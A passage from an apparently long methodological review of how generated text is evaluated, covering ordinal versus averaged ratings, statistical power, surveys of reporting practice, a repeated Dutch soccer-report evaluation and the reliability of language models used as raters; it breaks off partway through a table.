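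This is weak evidence for the method. Comparing three groups with a fourth on nine measures takes 27 tests, and one or two of those would be significant by chance alone. Syiem and Velloso applied no correction, whereas the original researchers ran one overall test per measure. The two methods' results could therefore differ because 27 tests are more likely than nine to produce a significant result.

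### A better program with a lower average

The main argument against averages is that they can put two programs in the wrong order. Suppose raters use a seven-point item with thresholds at −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Program A fills in templates, so its texts are all of similar quality, with a hidden mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Program B is usually better but less predictable, with a hidden mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives the share of texts that receive each rating:

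| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 5.50 |
| B | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 20% | 34% | 5.40 |

Program B has the higher hidden mean but the lower average rating because the scale stops at 7. Every text above 2 on the hidden scale gets a 7, however good it is. A third of B's texts are in that range, with an average hidden quality of 3.3, and many of them would have received an 8 or a 9 on a longer scale. Nearly all of B's bad texts are in the range where worse texts still get lower ratings. Uneven steps between ratings are not a factor, because the thresholds in this example are exactly one unit apart.

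The reversal is small, so a t-test would need about 2,300 independent ratings of each program to have an 80% chance of declaring A significantly better. A false alarm can occur with far fewer ratings. If both programs had a hidden mean of 1.0 and the same spreads as before, B's average rating would be 5.25, and the test would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference with about 380 ratings of each program, which many evaluations collect.

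Other summaries do better here. If someone draws one text from each program at random, B's text has the higher rating 44% of the time and A's 37%, so a rank-based comparison slightly favours B. An ordered probit model with a separate σ for each program recovers the right order if it has enough data. A model with one shared σ can't reproduce this table, because with equal spreads the program with the higher hidden mean always has the higher average rating. For the same reason, average ratings can't reverse the order if the programs vary about equally and raters use the same thresholds for both. Carifio and Perla also make an exception for unequal variance, though their concern was the F-test's error rate, not the order of the means.

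Whether B is the better program is also debatable. One in seven of its texts gets a 3 or lower, while A's texts almost never do. A company that wants to publish restaurant descriptions without checking them might sensibly choose A. The hidden mean is the right target for a researcher who wants to know which program writes better on average, but like the average rating, it doesn't reflect how much harm the failures do.

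Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating ratings as interval data can produce false alarms, missed differences and reversals. In one example, they compared audience ratings of two films. An interval analysis and an ordered probit model gave strong evidence for opposite conclusions about which film people liked more, and the ordered probit model fitted the actual distribution of ratings much better. Liddell and Kruschke warn that a researcher who has only the averages and standard deviations cannot be sure of noticing the problem, and they recommend fitting an ordered probit model from the start.

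Film ratings are an extreme case, because people who hate a film often give it the lowest mark and fans give it the highest. The comparison shows that reversals happen in real data, but not how often they happen when paid raters judge the fluency of generated sentences.

### Averages over several items

Liddell and Kruschke also reject the defence that these problems concern only single items and that a summed scale comes closer to interval data. Suppose raters in the example judge programs A and B on four fluency items with the same thresholds. The expected average of the four items equals the average of their expected ratings, so A still gets 5.50 and B gets 5.40. The scores are finer-grained, but the best texts still get the top rating on all four items. Extra items also reduce the random error, which makes it easier to mistake the wrong order for a solid finding.

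More items do help if they differ in difficulty. Suppose two items replace the four, one with the old thresholds and one with every threshold two units higher, perhaps "An editor could not improve this text". On the harder item, A averages 3.50 and B averages 3.74. The average of the two items is 4.50 for A and 4.57 for B, which is the right order.

A sum can come closer to interval data than its items do, but only if the items reach the top of the scale at different levels of quality. The overlapping fluency items from van der Lee and colleagues probably don't, and their high Cronbach's alpha is not evidence that they do.

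### How many ratings a study needs

Even if average ratings put the programs in the right order, a study can be too small to detect the difference between them. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and statisticians usually want it to be at least 80%. Low power also makes significant results less reliable. In a small study, only an unusually large observed difference counts as significant, so significant results tend to exaggerate the real difference, and some put the worse program ahead.

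Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the power of typical human evaluations by simulation. They fitted linear mixed models to several large sets of ratings. These models add terms for each rater and each text to an ordinary comparison of averages. They then generated artificial ratings with similar variation and counted how often a test found the difference they had built in.

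The most common design at a leading conference in 2019 had three raters and 100 texts. With the variation in most of the datasets, this design had too little power to detect differences between programs smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 1.2 points on a seven-point item. In the datasets with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.3 points took at least ten ratings for each of the 100 texts.

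Howcroft and Rieser pointed out that these artificial ratings were interval data, unlike the ratings people give. They repeated the exercise with ordered probit models fitted to six datasets of ratings of generated text. For every combination of settings, they simulated 100 experiments comparing two programs. The settings were 3 or 10 ratings per text; 50, 100 or 500 texts per program; low, average or high variation; and a true difference ranging from a quarter of the distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance. Each simulated rater judged only 25 texts, which is closer to real practice than having every rater judge every text.

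They analysed every simulated experiment with both an ordinal and a linear model. The ordinal model detected the difference more often in every setting, and its advantage was largest when the variation was high and the difference was small. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model had with 100. In the real data, nine of the twelve estimated differences between programs were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. Detecting a difference of that size with 100 texts and three ratings each required the ordinal model, unless variation was low.

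There are several reasons to doubt that ordinal models halve the number of texts needed. Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from the same kind of model that performed best in the comparison. With 100 experiments per setting, an estimated power of 80% could easily be off by eight percentage points. They also didn't simulate any pairs of equally good programs, so their results don't show whether the ordinal model finds false differences more often, which would make it look more powerful than it is.

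The estimate also conflicts with *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*. In its simulations, an ordinary test on ratings needed only about 25% more data than a test on the underlying continuous measurements. An ordinal model has to infer those measurements from the ratings, so it can't do better than a test that has them. In that setting, it could save at most about a fifth of the sample. The larger saving that Howcroft and Rieser found may come from the rater and text terms in their models, or from how the software calculates significance in small samples.

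Their other advice applies whichever model is used. Researchers had collected the ratings for one of the datasets again, giving raters training, more detailed instructions and a separate task for each quality. The raters agreed more closely, which makes differences between programs easier to detect in any analysis.

### Linear models in the study by van der Lee and colleagues

Van der Lee and colleagues analysed their fluency and correctness scores with linear mixed models. Their study was large, so power was not the main problem, but the scores may not be interval data.

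For the main result, the linear analysis seems defensible. The best training method raised fluency by just over a point. With the thresholds from the worked example, two equally fluent programs could differ that much in their ratings only if the worse-rated one had about eleven times the spread of the other. Such a program would get a 1 for about a fifth of its texts and a 7 for almost half of them. The mixed models also include terms for raters and subject areas, which a plain t-test would omit. Ignoring the raters produced many false differences in Steen and Markert's simulations, and it is often a more serious mistake than assuming equal steps.

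Comparisons between datasets are less secure. With the same thresholds and a standard deviation of 1, training that raises a program's hidden mean from 0 to 1 raises its average rating from 4.50 to 5.48, while training that raises the hidden mean from 2 to 3 raises the average only from 6.32 to 6.82. The hidden mean improves equally in both cases, but the effect estimated by a linear model would be about half as large in the second. Fluency in the restaurant texts was already close to the top of the scale, at 6.26, so a claim that training improved fluency more on one dataset than on another would depend heavily on the assumption of equal steps.

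The drop in correctness for the restaurant texts was near the middle of the scale, where the ceiling matters less. With so few raters, an ordinal model probably would not change the result much.

An ordinal model can also handle a scale of several items. A researcher can fit it to all 45,600 answers instead of averaging the four fluency marks, with terms for the text, the rater and the item. Each item then has its own place on the hidden scale. The simplest safeguard would be to run this analysis alongside the linear one and report whether both rank the programs in the same order. If they do, most people will prefer the averages because they are easier to read.

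### What an average assumes about preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use economics to analyze the same practice. They treat a rating as an estimate of utility, the benefit a rater gets from a text, and a program as a lottery over the texts it might generate. Ranking programs by average rating then reflects raters' preferences only if several assumptions hold.

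Averaging ratings requires that raters see the points as equally spaced, but even when they do, the averages can rank programs in the wrong order. Suppose a rater feels utility on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Every text by the first program has a utility of 2.9 and gets a 3. Half of the second program's texts have a utility of 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half have a utility of 3.1 and get a 4. The first program has the higher average utility, 2.9 against 2.6, but the lower average rating, 3.0 against 3.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can cause such reversals only when the average utilities differ by less than one point, as they often do in published comparisons.

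Raters must also use the scale in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give only scores between 0 and 10, and another only scores between 90 and 100. Averaging scores across raters makes sense only if they all agree on which texts are the best and worst possible and on what scores those texts should get. For translation, a researcher can fix the ends of the scale by showing raters a correct and an incorrect version. Stories have no such fixed ends, because a story can be excellent in very different ways.

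A further assumption, called independence in economics, is that mixing the same proportion of a third kind of output into both programs leaves the preference between them unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of offensive text. If a small share of it makes either program unusable, a customer who preferred one program will become indifferent between them, although that program still has the higher average utility. The example concerns people who choose a program more than people who rate its texts, but it shows that a program with a good average can still be unusable.

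Their alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, skips scoring individual texts. In their experiment, 90 crowd workers read stories that human writers and four sizes of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, had written for five prompts. The workers then estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another. The researchers averaged these estimates and tested whether they differed from 50%. The same workers also rated the stories on a five-point item.

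| Comparison | Expected result | Estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 and humans | Humans better | 42%* | −0.82* |
| Second-smallest and smallest | First better | 69%* | 0.64* |
| Second-largest and second-smallest | First better | 63%* | 0.32 |
| Largest and second-largest | First better | 58%* | 0.24 |
| Humans and largest | No difference | 54% | −0.39* |

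An asterisk marks a significant difference. The probability estimates matched all five expected results, and the ratings matched two.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's expectations are partly guesses. They assumed that larger models write better stories and relied on earlier research for the comparisons with humans. The average ratings for the four sizes of GPT-3 always pointed in the expected direction, but two of the three differences were not significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject low power as an explanation because they calculated that their tests had power close to 1. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since a test that is almost certain to detect a difference as large as the observed one would have found the observed one significant. Card and colleagues also advise against calculating power from the outcome of the same experiment.

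The method looks more sensitive than single ratings, but the experiment does not show that ratings distort people's preferences. The probability estimates measure only how confident people are that one program is better, so a tiny but obvious improvement could get the same 90% as a huge one. The method also needs many different raters, so it would be hard to use with a few experts.

### Comparisons without equal steps

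Evaluations often combine people's ratings with automatic scores, and only the automatic scores have meaningful differences. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) propose using both without turning the ratings into evenly spaced numbers or choosing weights for the criteria. They consider every scoring rule that respects the order of the ratings and the size of the differences in the automatic scores. One text-generation method beats another only if its average is at least as high under all of these rules. If each method has the higher average under some rules, the two remain unranked.

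Garces Arias and colleagues applied this to 50 openings of encyclopedia and news articles. Each opening had one human continuation and five from a small language model, each generated with a different procedure for choosing words. Two of the researchers rated all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from, and software gave each text a combined score for coherence, diversity and predictability. The test showed that none of the five procedures beat the human texts on all three measures (the two researchers' ratings and the software score). This result held if at most one of the 50 openings came from an unrepresentative source, but two could have changed it.

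The result is modest because the method ranks one program above another only under strict conditions. It would not rank programs A and B on their ratings alone, because A's texts get at least a 5 more often (98% against 73%), while B's get a 7 more often (34% against 2%). Which program is better depends on how much more a 7 is worth than a 5, which the raters did not specify.

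## What surveys of papers and repeated studies show

Several groups of researchers have surveyed large numbers of published papers to count how people evaluate generated text. The counts cover what papers report, which is not always what their authors did. If a paper doesn't mention rater training, the raters may have had none, or the authors may have left it out to save space. Other researchers have repeated earlier evaluations with new raters, which shows how much the original scores depended on who gave them.

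### Single items and unexplained averages

Amidei and colleagues examined 135 papers from ten years of conferences on natural language generation. In 85 of them, people rated texts on an ordered scale, most often with five points. Amidei and colleagues classed 37 of these papers as using a Likert scale. Only one of the 37 added up or averaged its items, and the other 36 analysed them one by one.

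The figure of 37 is unreliable because 64 papers either left out the kind of scale they used or named it imprecisely. Some of the 36 probably asked one question per quality and used "Likert" for any row of numbered points, so they had nothing to sum. Either way, hardly any papers in this sample had a summed score to which Cronbach's alpha would apply.

Of the 85 papers, 68 treated their ratings as interval data, and three of those gave a reason. Amidei and colleagues inferred the treatment from each paper's statistics, counting papers that used parametric statistics as interval and those that used only rank-based or similar statistics as ordinal (14 papers). Three papers gave too little information to tell. This rule can't distinguish authors who believed the points were evenly spaced from those who reported an average out of habit. The small number of papers that gave a reason is more informative,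 because it supports Jamieson's complaint that researchers rarely mention the assumption.

*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. About 50 of the papers included a human evaluation, and only 34% of those reported how many ratings were collected for each quality. The number ranged from one to four and was most often one.

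In their 2019 survey, van der Lee and colleagues recommend either several seven-point items per quality or a ranking task. They argue, among other things, that Cronbach's alpha cannot be calculated from a single item, and that five seven-point items offer 35 points of discrimination where one offers seven, although the sum of five items has only 31 possible values, from 5 to 35. Van der Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether several items would make ratings as reliable as rankings.

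### Fifteen meanings of fluency

Most papers that use one item give the quality a familiar name. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, tried to find out what these names meant. Of the 578 papers at the main conferences on natural language generation between 2000 and 2019, 165 reported a human evaluation. These 165 papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, and used 204 different names for the qualities.

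Nine of the researchers then read each paper's definitions, questions and instructions and grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to measure. This reduced the 204 names to 71 distinct qualities. Some names also covered several qualities. Evaluations of "fluency" fell into 15 groups, including grammaticality, readability, similarity to human writing and combinations of these. "Readability" fell into ten groups and "clarity" into four.

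Some of the combinations came from the questions. In fifty evaluations, a single question asked about two or more qualities, such as how grammatical and readable a text is.

The papers often gave the coders little information about which quality was being rated. They didn't define the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations, didn't give the wording of the question in 311, and didn't name the quality in 98.

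The coders' agreement was poor. When all nine worked separately on the same ten papers, Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of quality was 0.12. It was 0.19 when they worked in pairs and 0.25 for the five people who agreed best with everyone else. Howcroft and colleagues revised the instructions once more before coding the full set but did not measure agreement again. Another team might therefore have found a different number of meanings of fluency.

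The coders were specialists who spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper, yet they often disagreed about what it had measured. They disagreed partly because they had to choose among 71 categories with fine distinctions, and partly because the papers left out definitions. A reader who wants to compare a fluency score of 5.4 in one paper with 5.8 in another usually can't check whether the raters answered similar questions.

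### Raters, texts and what papers leave out

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, sampled papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025 and kept 284 in which people judged long-form text such as summaries, dialogue or stories. Five people checked the papers for 20 details a reader would want to know, and counted a detail as reported if the paper included any information about it.

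| | 2018 papers (van der Lee and colleagues) | 2024–2025 papers (Mei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of raters | 4 | 3 |
| Median number of texts | 100 | 170 |
| Papers that state the number of raters | 55% | 77% |
| Papers that report rater agreement | 12.5% | 46% |

Reporting seems to have improved, particularly for agreement. However, the 2018 papers include machine translation and the later ones don't, so some of the change may come from the choice of papers. The number of raters has not grown.

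The small number of raters matters because in 83% of the 2018 papers that gave the figures, every rater judged every text. This design often produced false differences between programs in Steen and Markert's simulations, and rating more texts, as the later papers seem to have done, doesn't solve the problem.

None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to decide how many texts to rate. The median paper covered seven of the 20 points, and only about half included guidelines for the raters. Without them, another researcher can't tell whether "fluency" meant grammar, naturalness or both.

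Mei and colleagues' own paper reports such details inconsistently. They checked their coders on five papers and report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for the yes-or-no questions. Later they use their own study in a sample paragraph that shows other researchers how to describe a study briefly, and there they give 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for the same questions. The figures for multiple-choice questions also differ. The coding is moderately reliable by either set of figures, but a reader can't tell which set is right.

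Researchers also document evaluations of a program's output less thoroughly than the building of datasets. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 and used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text. For each task, they calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Tasks that judged a program's output scored consistently lower than tasks that created a dataset, and more often lacked information about recruitment, pay, training and quality control.

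The model's extractions agreed with human coding of 72 tasks about as well as the human coders had agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 versus 0.59). Both values are modest. Agreement was high for clear facts, such as payment, and lower where the coder had to interpret a vague description.

Survey results can vary greatly depending on how a reported detail is defined. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that 90% of tasks came with information about recruitment, whereas Mei and colleagues found that 65% of papers said nothing about the recruitment platform. Both can be right, because a paper that says only "we recruited students" gives information about recruitment without naming a platform.

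In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the largest conferences in the field, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and kept improving afterwards, but more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate gain. They couldn't rule out an effect, because they had no comparable group of papers without a checklist and because a similar list at another conference may have raised awareness before 2022.

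The surveys also caution that a missing detail doesn't prove the researchers skipped the step. Researchers who report no alpha may not have calculated it, or may have left it out because it was low. The surveys can't distinguish these cases, and leaving out low alphas would make the published ones higher on average than alphas in general.

### Recent trends in human evaluation

Two large surveys disagree about whether human evaluation is declining. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used three language models to read 14,171 papers from four conferences and narrowed these to 3,334 on generating open-ended text. The share of these papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The share that used a language model to judge the texts rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

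Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found no trend in how often papers on text generation include a human evaluation. The share has been between 34% and 42% every year since 2018.

The counts that Mei and colleagues made while selecting their sample help explain the difference. In 2023, 446 of 731 papers on long-form generation (61%) included a human evaluation. In 2025, 872 of 2,018 did (43%). As a share of all papers at these conferences, though, human evaluations rose from 19% to 22%. Researchers are running more human evaluations, but the number of papers on text generation has grown faster. A survey that defines text generation narrowly will therefore tend to show a fall, while one that defines it broadly may not.

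The fall in human ratings is also hard to attribute to language models. Yang and colleagues adjusted for task type, conference and the use of model judges, and found that papers in 2025 were 0.86 times as likely as those in 2020 to include human ratings, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.00. Papers that used a model as judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human ratings as papers that did not.

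Among papers with a human evaluation, Schmidtová and colleagues found Likert ratings in 13.8% in 2015 and 28.7% in 2025. Their search looks for words, and authors use "Likert" loosely, so the rise doesn't show how many studies used several items per quality. They also tried to extract the number of raters and the agreement between them, but dropped these figures as unreliable.

The qualities that people rate have also changed. The share of these papers that mention faithfulness, meaning that a text sticks to its source, rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025, while mentions of fluency and grammaticality became less common. This fits the GEM results, where fluency ratings were already clustered near the top of the scale and ratings of additions and omissions were not.

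Both surveys worked from the names of qualities. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the names into a standard list without the papers' definitions. If "fluency" has even half of the 15 meanings that Howcroft and colleagues found, a trend in the word's use is weak evidence of what raters were judging.

### One question per quality in 2025 and 2026

*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) tested programs that turn a formal description of a sentence's meaning into English or Chinese. Six students, native speakers of the two languages, rated each sentence once for fluency and once for adequacy on a four-point scale. They rated fluency before seeing the reference sentence, which reduces the chance that the content affected the fluency rating.

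In this study the single items worked fairly well. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.72 for English fluency and 0.55 for Chinese fluency, far higher than for most of the crowdsourced ratings in the earlier experiments. But each survey had only 25 sentences, so when two raters correlate at 0.72, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.87. Correlation also doesn't show whether one rater scores more harshly than another.

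*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) used three five-point items to check a set of generated sentences. For fluency, raters judged whether a sentence "sound[s] natural to a native speaker". The mean fluency rating was 4.53, and the paper reports 97.7% agreement, counting two raters as agreeing if their marks differed by at most one point.

That agreement figure is close to what chance would produce. If nobody gave a 1 or a 2, a mean of 4.53 and the reported standard deviation of 0.56 imply that about 56% of the marks were 5, 41% were 4 and 3% were 3. Two marks drawn at random would then differ by at most one point about 96% of the time. The raters may well have agreed that the sentences were good, but the agreement figure doesn't show that they could pick out the worse ones.

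The instructions may also have raised the ratings. Raters who gave 3 or less on any item were asked to rewrite the sentence. The rewriting was optional, but a rater in a hurry could avoid the request by giving every item at least a 4.

Neither study could report Cronbach's alpha, but this matters little because readers mainly want to know whether other raters would give similar marks. The 2025 paper answers that question better than any number of extra fluency items would have.

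### Repeating the PASS evaluation

The most direct way to find out whether other raters would give similar marks is to repeat the evaluation with them. *Another PASS* (Mille, Castro Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2017 evaluation of PASS, a program that writes Dutch soccer reports, for ReproGen, a shared task in which teams repeat published human evaluations. It used the same 20 reports, the same four seven-point items in Dutch and the same number of raters.

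| Score | 2017 raters | 2021 raters | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Written in proper Dutch" | 5.34 | 6.22 | 18.3 |
| "Easily readable" | 5.41 | 6.06 | 13.7 |
| Fluency (both items) | 5.36 | 6.14 | 16.4 |
| "Message completely clear" | 5.75 | 6.36 | 12.0 |
| "Immediately understood" | 5.52 | 6.23 | 14.6 |
| Clarity (both items) | 5.64 | 6.30 | 13.2 |

All the scores went up. Changing the raters raised fluency by 0.78 points, more than twice the gap of about 0.3 between PASS and student writers in the 2018 comparison.

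The texts were identical, so they can't explain the rise. Chance differences in who was chosen as a rater are also unlikely to explain it. Even if all the reported spread in fluency ratings came from lasting differences between raters, the difference between two groups of 20 would have a standard error of about 0.22, and the rise is three and a half times that.

The original raters were people whom a researcher approached in a university science building, and their average age was 20.6. The new raters averaged 36.8, and some of them knew the researchers. Pandemic restrictions also forced a switch from printed questionnaires to an online spreadsheet. Mille and colleagues think the different raters account for a sizeable part of the change. People who know the researchers may give higher ratings, but age, acquaintance and format all changed together in a single repetition, so their effects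 can't be separated.

The coefficient of variation in the last column is the standard deviation of the repeated scores divided by their mean, as a percentage, with a correction for having only two scores. With two scores, this is almost exactly their difference divided by their mean. For fluency, Mille and colleagues first shifted the scale from 1–7 to 0–6, which gives averages of 4.36 and 5.14. The difference of 0.78 divided by the mean of 4.75 is 16.4%.

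Without the shift, the same ratings would give a coefficient of about 13.5%, because the coefficient depends on where the numbering starts, which is arbitrary. The shift is useful for comparing studies that number their points differently. Clarity and fluency were rated on the same seven points, so their coefficients are comparable, and clarity was somewhat more repeatable. Mille and colleagues decline to say whether 13% or 16% is good, because there were too few other repetitions to compare with.

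In the repeated study, Mille and colleagues used the categories of Howcroft and colleagues to classify "proper Dutch" as grammaticality and "easily readable" as readability, so the two-item fluency score mixes two qualities. Averaging the items hides a difference between the groups: the first rated the reports slightly lower on grammaticality than on readability, and the second rated them higher on grammaticality.

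The original papers reported no measure of internal consistency, but the repetition reported some correlations between items. The two clarity items correlate at 0.74, which corresponds to a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.85. That is good by the usual standards, but the scale's average still rose by two thirds of a point when different people used it, a shift that Cronbach's alpha cannot detect.

Some of the 2017 conclusions held up. Both groups rated clarity above fluency, and both averages were well above the neutral 4. The 2017 study covered only one program, so the repetition can't show whether a ranking of programs would also have held up. It might have, because a generous group gives every program higher ratings. But a published average from one study should not serve as the benchmark for a program rated in another.

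Even if the new raters had reproduced 5.36 exactly, that would not have shown that the items measure fluency, since two groups can share a misreading. The categories of Howcroft and colleagues make understanding a text immediately a stricter requirement than understanding it at all, so the item about immediate understanding should get lower ratings than the one about a clear message. It did in both studies. This is modest evidence of validity, since raters needed only to notice the word "immediately" to rate that item lower.

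Mille and colleagues could not have repeated the study from the published paper alone. They learned by email from the original researchers how the reports were selected, where the raters came from and that nobody had checked the questionnaires for missing answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier work which found that many human evaluations can't be fully reproduced because the papers leave out essential information about the raters, materials, instructions and procedures. The missing definitions and questions that the surveys count therefore also prevent other researchers from checking whether a repeated study would produce similar scores.

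## Language models as raters

The 2021 repetition of the PASS study needed 20 new people. A researcher who uses a language model as the rater can repeat a study in an afternoon, using the same instructions, and get nearly the same answers. But the usual checks measure something different in this case, because one rater has given every answer.

### Items answered in one reply

When a language model rates several items in one reply, its earlier answers become input for the later ones. If it rates all seven items from van der Lee and colleagues this way, a 6 for "clear" is already part of the input when it picks a number for "coherent". One mistake can also affect several ratings. A model that misreads the table and takes Wildwood for a Samoan restaurant will probably get "factual", "accurate" and "complete" all wrong. The seven answers can therefore have a high Cronbach's alpha without being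 seven separate observations.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested what can be learned about a model rater from internal consistency. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions and gave each question a checklist of ten claims, so the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, marked each claim as present or absent. Cronbach's alpha was 0.522 for the model's verdicts on 180 answers and 0.523 for the correct verdicts.

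The model got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered alpha to about 0.47, but the model's errors were clustered, which kept alpha higher. In simulations with the same error rate, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. The model's error rates were more useful than alpha. It accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A rater like that would often overlook that a sentence about Wildwood omits "not family friendly".

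Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, provide evidence by analogy, since their study did not concern text rating. They had 37 models answer a 68-item workplace questionnaire in the role of 263 real Lithuanian employees who had answered it themselves. The models worked from profiles that gave details such as age, education and job. On the scale for attitudes to change, the employees' Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, and no model's alpha differed from that by more than 0.08. But the heterotrait-monotrait ratio exceeded 0.85 for 67% of the pairs of subscales in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the employees'. The models' answers therefore distinguished less clearly between the qualities being measured, and alpha barely reflected this difference.

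A model playing an employee has to guess its answers, but a model rating a text can check them against the text. The analogy therefore doesn't establish that models that rate text have the same fault, though it is a reason to examine the correlations between scales.

### Repeated runs of one model

Researchers often run a model several times on each text and calculate an agreement coefficient over the runs. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) did this in *iRULER* to check the scoring in a tool that gives writers feedback. GPT-4.1 scored each of 640 essays by learners of English five times, and the researchers treated the five runs as five raters. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for content and 0.92 for language use. Weighted kappa between the model's average scores and those of human experts was only 0.52 for content and 0.66 for language use.

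Bai and colleagues correctly label the two results as reliability within the model and agreement with experts. A paper that reported only the first would seem to have five raters in close agreement. Bai and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0, so high repeatability is unsurprising. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, at a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed when a judge model ran again.

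Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separated repeatability from agreement with generalizability theory. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Consistent differences between essays on the same topic had a variance of 13,716. The models' differing reactions to particular essays had a variance of 3,471, and the differences between runs 1,877. These figures give the following reliabilities for ranking essays on one topic, if the aim is a ranking that other models would reproduce:

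| Scores for each essay | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One run of one model | 0.72 |
| Three runs of one model | 0.77 |
| Unlimited runs of one model | 0.80 |
| One run each of three models | 0.88 |

A researcher who studied only one model would mistake that model's idiosyncratic ratings of particular essays for real differences between the essays, and would estimate the reliability of a single run at 0.90 instead of 0.72. Extra runs reduce only the random part of the error, as extra items do with a human rater.

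Different models are not fully independent raters either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Five models from one company therefore provide less evidence than five independent raters would.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they agree with people. In Sunkavalli's study, every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it. The human scores came from online practice platforms, and their reliability is unknown. On a set of English essays scored by two trained people, the two people's average severity differed by about 1% of the scale, and the models' by 15% to 33%.

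### Prompts, scales and versions

Rewording the instructions may change how a model applies a criterion such as "fluency", whereas a person who has understood the term will probably apply it in much the same way. The wording of the prompt is therefore another source of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats differently worded versions of the same prompt as a sample from a larger set, as generalizability theory treats raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot study that varies everything likely to vary in use, then calculating how many texts, prompts and runs the main study needs.

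Design choices can have large effects on language models' judgments. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. On a separate task of marking answers right or wrong, detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although accuracy rarely changed much.

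Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, can estimate such effects for ratings with several points. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the graded response model, which resembles the ordered probit model:

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − β)).

Here θ is the hidden quality of the text, β is the quality at which the judge becomes likely to give a rating of k or more, and α is how sharply the judge separates good texts from bad. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each version of the prompt (the original, one with typing errors, one with different line breaks, and a paraphrase) gets its own α and β, as if it were a separate item.

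Zhu objects to treating a reliability below 0.7 in this model as a sign that a language model cannot judge. Like every reliability coefficient, the value also falls when the texts are similar in quality. The estimates for the separate prompts are less affected by this problem, because a researcher can compare them on the same texts.

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity along with the quality of each text. Sunkavalli used it, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also applies it to model judges. It is useful for tracking new versions of a model. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the scores of the same essays fell by 133 points on average. Researchers may also lose access to a model they have used before. The provider of one of the study's twelve models cut off access before the model could rate the English essays.

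### Confusing one quality with another

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged texts in 18 specific ways and checked which of 11 ratings fell. This is the best kind of test for a fluency or correctness scale. One text was a summary of a conversation in which Brian advises Josh to buy a Samsung tablet because other brands are better than Apple. In one damaged version, Brian says that Apple is the best brand and that Josh should avoid Samsung. This version is as fluent as the original, so only the ratings of its content should drop.

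The table gives the average drop in the ratings by GPT-3.5, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Damage | Fluency | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
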